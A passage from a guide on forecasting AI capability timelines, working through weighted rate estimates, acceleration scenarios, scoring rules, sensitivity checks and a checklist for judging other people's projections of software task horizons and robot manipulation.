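| Weights for trend, experts and models | 60%, 30%, 10% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Combined rate | 2.27 | 0.50 |
| 80% range for the rate | 1.5 to 3.5 | 0.25 to 1.0 |
| Time to threshold | 18 months (11 to 27) | 4 years (2 to 8) |

The domains need different units. Robots have a success rate of 12%, which is −2 in log-odds, and the threshold is 50%, which is 0, so they are two units short. The OECD's levels would not work here because the steps between them may be unequal.

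The measured software rate of 2.8 doublings a year corresponds to METR's doubling time of 131 days. The assessor expects growth in computing power to slow from fourfold to threefold a year while efficiency keeps tripling. Effective compute would then grow ninefold a year instead of twelvefold, which lowers the rate by 12%, to 2.5. The assessor does not adjust the rate for robots, because the measured rate already reflects the shortage of training data.

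The experts' software rate of 1.7 doublings a year is the one that LEAP's panellists implied for 2026. To combine the three rates, the assessor raises each to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

software: 2.5^0.6 × 1.7^0.3 × 3.0^0.1 = 2.27 doublings a year

manipulation: 0.5^0.4 × 0.4^0.4 × 0.8^0.2 = 0.50 units a year

This is a weighted geometric mean. It suits rates because it treats estimates of half and double the true rate as equally wrong.

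Software would reach the threshold around the autumn of 2027, 18 months after April 2026, with a range from March 2027 to June 2028. A range should at least cover the disagreement between the three sources, and this one does, since their rates lie between 1.7 and 3.0.

### Choosing the weights

If the sources make independent errors, the best weight for each is proportional to one divided by the square of its typical error. Suppose past estimates of software rates were typically off by 20% when they came from trends, 28% from experts and 49% from language models. The weights would be about 60%, 30% and 10%, as in the table.

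Nobody has measured these errors for projections over several years, so in practice the weights are a judgement, though there are reasons for their order. Software has a long series of test results, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament the median forecast was no more accurate than an extended trend. Language models have no track record of projecting rates over several years. Robotics has fewer results to fit a line to, so its trend gets less weight and the experts get more.

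Shared errors can change the weights dramatically. With only the trend and the experts, and independent errors of 20% and 28%, the trend should get 66% of the weight. If the experts mostly extend the same trend in their heads, so that the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the formula becomes

trend's weight = (28² − 0.7 × 20 × 28) / (20² + 28² − 2 × 0.7 × 20 × 28) = 0.98

The experts' estimates should now get only 2% of the weight, because they add little except noise. An assessor should therefore ask experts what they know that the trend doesn't show, such as a new training method or a shortage of chips. Experts who can provide such information should get more weight than those who only give another estimate.

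Equal weights are a reasonable check when the errors are unknown. For software, they give 2.34 doublings a year, which changes the result by less than a month. For manipulation, they give 0.54 units a year, which shortens the wait from 4 years to 3.7. If the result had changed much more, the assessor would need good reasons for the chosen weights.

### Why the average arrival is later

The time range for manipulation is lopsided, because halving the rate adds four years to the central estimate while doubling it saves only two.

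This pulls the average arrival time later. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the rate is 0.25, a 50% chance that it is 0.5 and a 25% chance that it is 1.0. Then

average rate = 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.56 units a year

time at the average rate = 2 / 0.56 = 3.6 years

average time = 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.5 years

An assessor who averages the rates before dividing will give a date almost a year too early. The median avoids this problem because it is four years whether the assessor takes it before or after dividing. If there is even a small chance that progress stops for good, the average waiting time is infinite, but the median barely changes.

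### Adding a branch for acceleration

The projection described so far holds each rate constant. Since AI may speed up its own development, the assessor should also calculate what happens if the rates rise.

For software, the OECD's assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before is easy to add. At 2.27 doublings a year, the first doubling takes 5.3 months. The time for 3.32 doublings is then

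5.3 × (1 − 0.9^3.32) / 0.1 = 16 months

Acceleration saves only about two months because the threshold is close. It saves more when the threshold is further away. Reaching a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, would take 37 months at the constant rate and 28 with acceleration.

The OECD team call their 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show how other values would change the projected date. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, AI would reach the level of their accelerating scenario in 2027. At 3% it would do so in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037.

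Suppose AI's help with research makes progress in physical manipulation 1.25 times as fast after two years. Robots cover the first unit in those two years and the second in 1.6, for a total of 3.6 years instead of four.

To turn these branches into a forecast, the assessor has to give them odds. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the rate for manipulation stays constant, a 20% chance that it accelerates in this way and a 10% chance that progress stalls. Reaching the threshold within five years requires a constant rate of at least 0.4 units a year. If the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve that matches the 80% range in the table, the chance of that is 66%. In the accelerating branch an initial rate of 0.35 is enough, and the chance is 75%. Overall,

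chance within five years = 0.7 × 66% + 0.2 × 75% + 0.1 × 0% = 61%

An outcome can count for or against this figure, which is not true of a scenario without odds.

### Four tests

The combined rate should predict better than a simple trend line. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, the measured software trend alone predicts a horizon of 111 hours by April 2027, while the combined rate predicts 77. A result below 92 hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would favour the combined rate, and a result above it would favour the trend line. If the trend line keeps predicting better, the assessor should drop the extra steps.

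To backtest the projection, the assessor reruns the whole procedure from a past date, including the adjustment and the weights. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, the trend alone predicts a horizon of about 11 hours for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the combined rate predicts about nine and a half. METR measured around 16 hours or longer, so the combined rate did worse than the trend alone, even though its expert rate came from a survey taken after the model's release. One model is too little evidence to reject the experts, but it's a reason to be wary of giving them more weight in software. A backtest can include language models' estimates only for events the models could not have learned about in training.

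The assessor can score a probability forecast with the Brier score, on which lower is better. The 61% forecast scores (1 − 0.61)² = 0.15 if robots reach the threshold within five years and 0.61² = 0.37 if they don't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Assessors get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. An assessor who believes 61% but reports 90% to sound decisive has an expected score of 0.61 × 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.81 = 0.32, where lower is better. Reporting 61% lowers it to 0.24. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Nguyen and Fithian used several such rules to compare ways of estimating time horizons. They repeatedly held back part of METR's data and predicted it from the rest, and their own estimates scored better than METR's.

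One forecast is very weak evidence of an assessor's skill, so it takes many to distinguish skill from luck. If an assessor gives 61% to ten unrelated events and six of them happen, the average score is 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%.

A range needs a different score. A common one is

score = width of the range + (2 / α) × distance by which the outcome misses it

where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range. For an 80% range α is 0.2, so each unit of error costs ten times as much as a unit of width. A wide range costs something every time, but a narrow one that misses costs much more.

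In January 2026, Cotra gave a 60% range (α = 0.4) of about 15 to 40 hours for METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year. That range is 1.4 doublings wide. If the true horizon turns out to be 100 hours, close to Cotra's revised guess, the range misses by 1.3 doublings. The miss is multiplied by 2/α, or 5, so the score is 1.4 + 5 × 1.3, or about 8. A range of 10 to 150 hours would include the true horizon and score only its width, 3.9 doublings. If the horizon were 24 hours, both ranges would include it and the narrower one would score better, with 1.4 against 3.9.

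**Sensitivity.** The assessor changes one input at a time and recalculates the result. For software, this gives:

| Change | Time to threshold (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Measure the trend since 2019 | 23 |
| Measure the trend since 2024 | 14 |
| Make no adjustment for inputs | 16 |
| Give the sources equal weights | 17 |
| Start from 8 hours | 23 |
| Start from 32 hours | 12 |
| Make each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 16 |
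| Start from a horizon 33 times shorter | 44 |

The last row uses the gap that Naam found between METR's measure and OpenAI's own research tasks. This delays the projected date when AI will do four weeks of real research work by more than two years. It matters more than any other choice in the table, so the assessor should spend more time deciding which tasks count than adjusting the weights.

The starting level is also uncertain, since it lies at the limit of what METR can measure reliably. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. That would make the software date two or three months earlier.

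Raising the threshold for manipulation from 50% to 80% of household tasks lengthens the projected wait from 4 years to 6.8. A robot that fails at half of its chores is of limited use, so the higher threshold may be the one that matters to a buyer.

### A checklist for other people's projections

Most readers will use a projection that someone else made. Eight questions cover the main ways it can go wrong:

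1. **Scale.** What does one unit mean, and are the steps equal? For task lengths, check the success rate and whether a day means 8 hours or 24.
2. **Data date.** When did the evidence end? At a doubling time of 131 days, a software horizon that is a year old is too low by a factor of about seven.
3. **Assessors.** Who gave the estimates, how many were there, and what do they know about this domain? For language models, look for the exact versions and prompts.
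4. **Independence.** Do the sources share data or people? Hobbs and colleagues consulted the team writing the *International AI Safety Report*, which then used their scenarios. Britain's Government Office for Science cites that report, and the British and OECD scenarios both use METR's data. Agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it looks.
5. **Rate assumption.** Does the rate stay constant, slow down or speed up, and on which scale? If the projection covers several domains, check whether their relative speeds can change.
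6. **Range.** What probability does the range have, and does it allow for errors in the starting level as well as the rate?
7. **Track record.** Has the method beaten a simple trend line on results that its authors could not have seen?
8. **Next revision.** When will the authors update it, and will they show what changed? The Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios in June 2026, with a table comparing the two sets. METR keeps a dated list of changes to its time horizons, including a mistake that it corrected in March 2026. A software projection needs a new starting level every few months, while one for household robots can probably wait a year.
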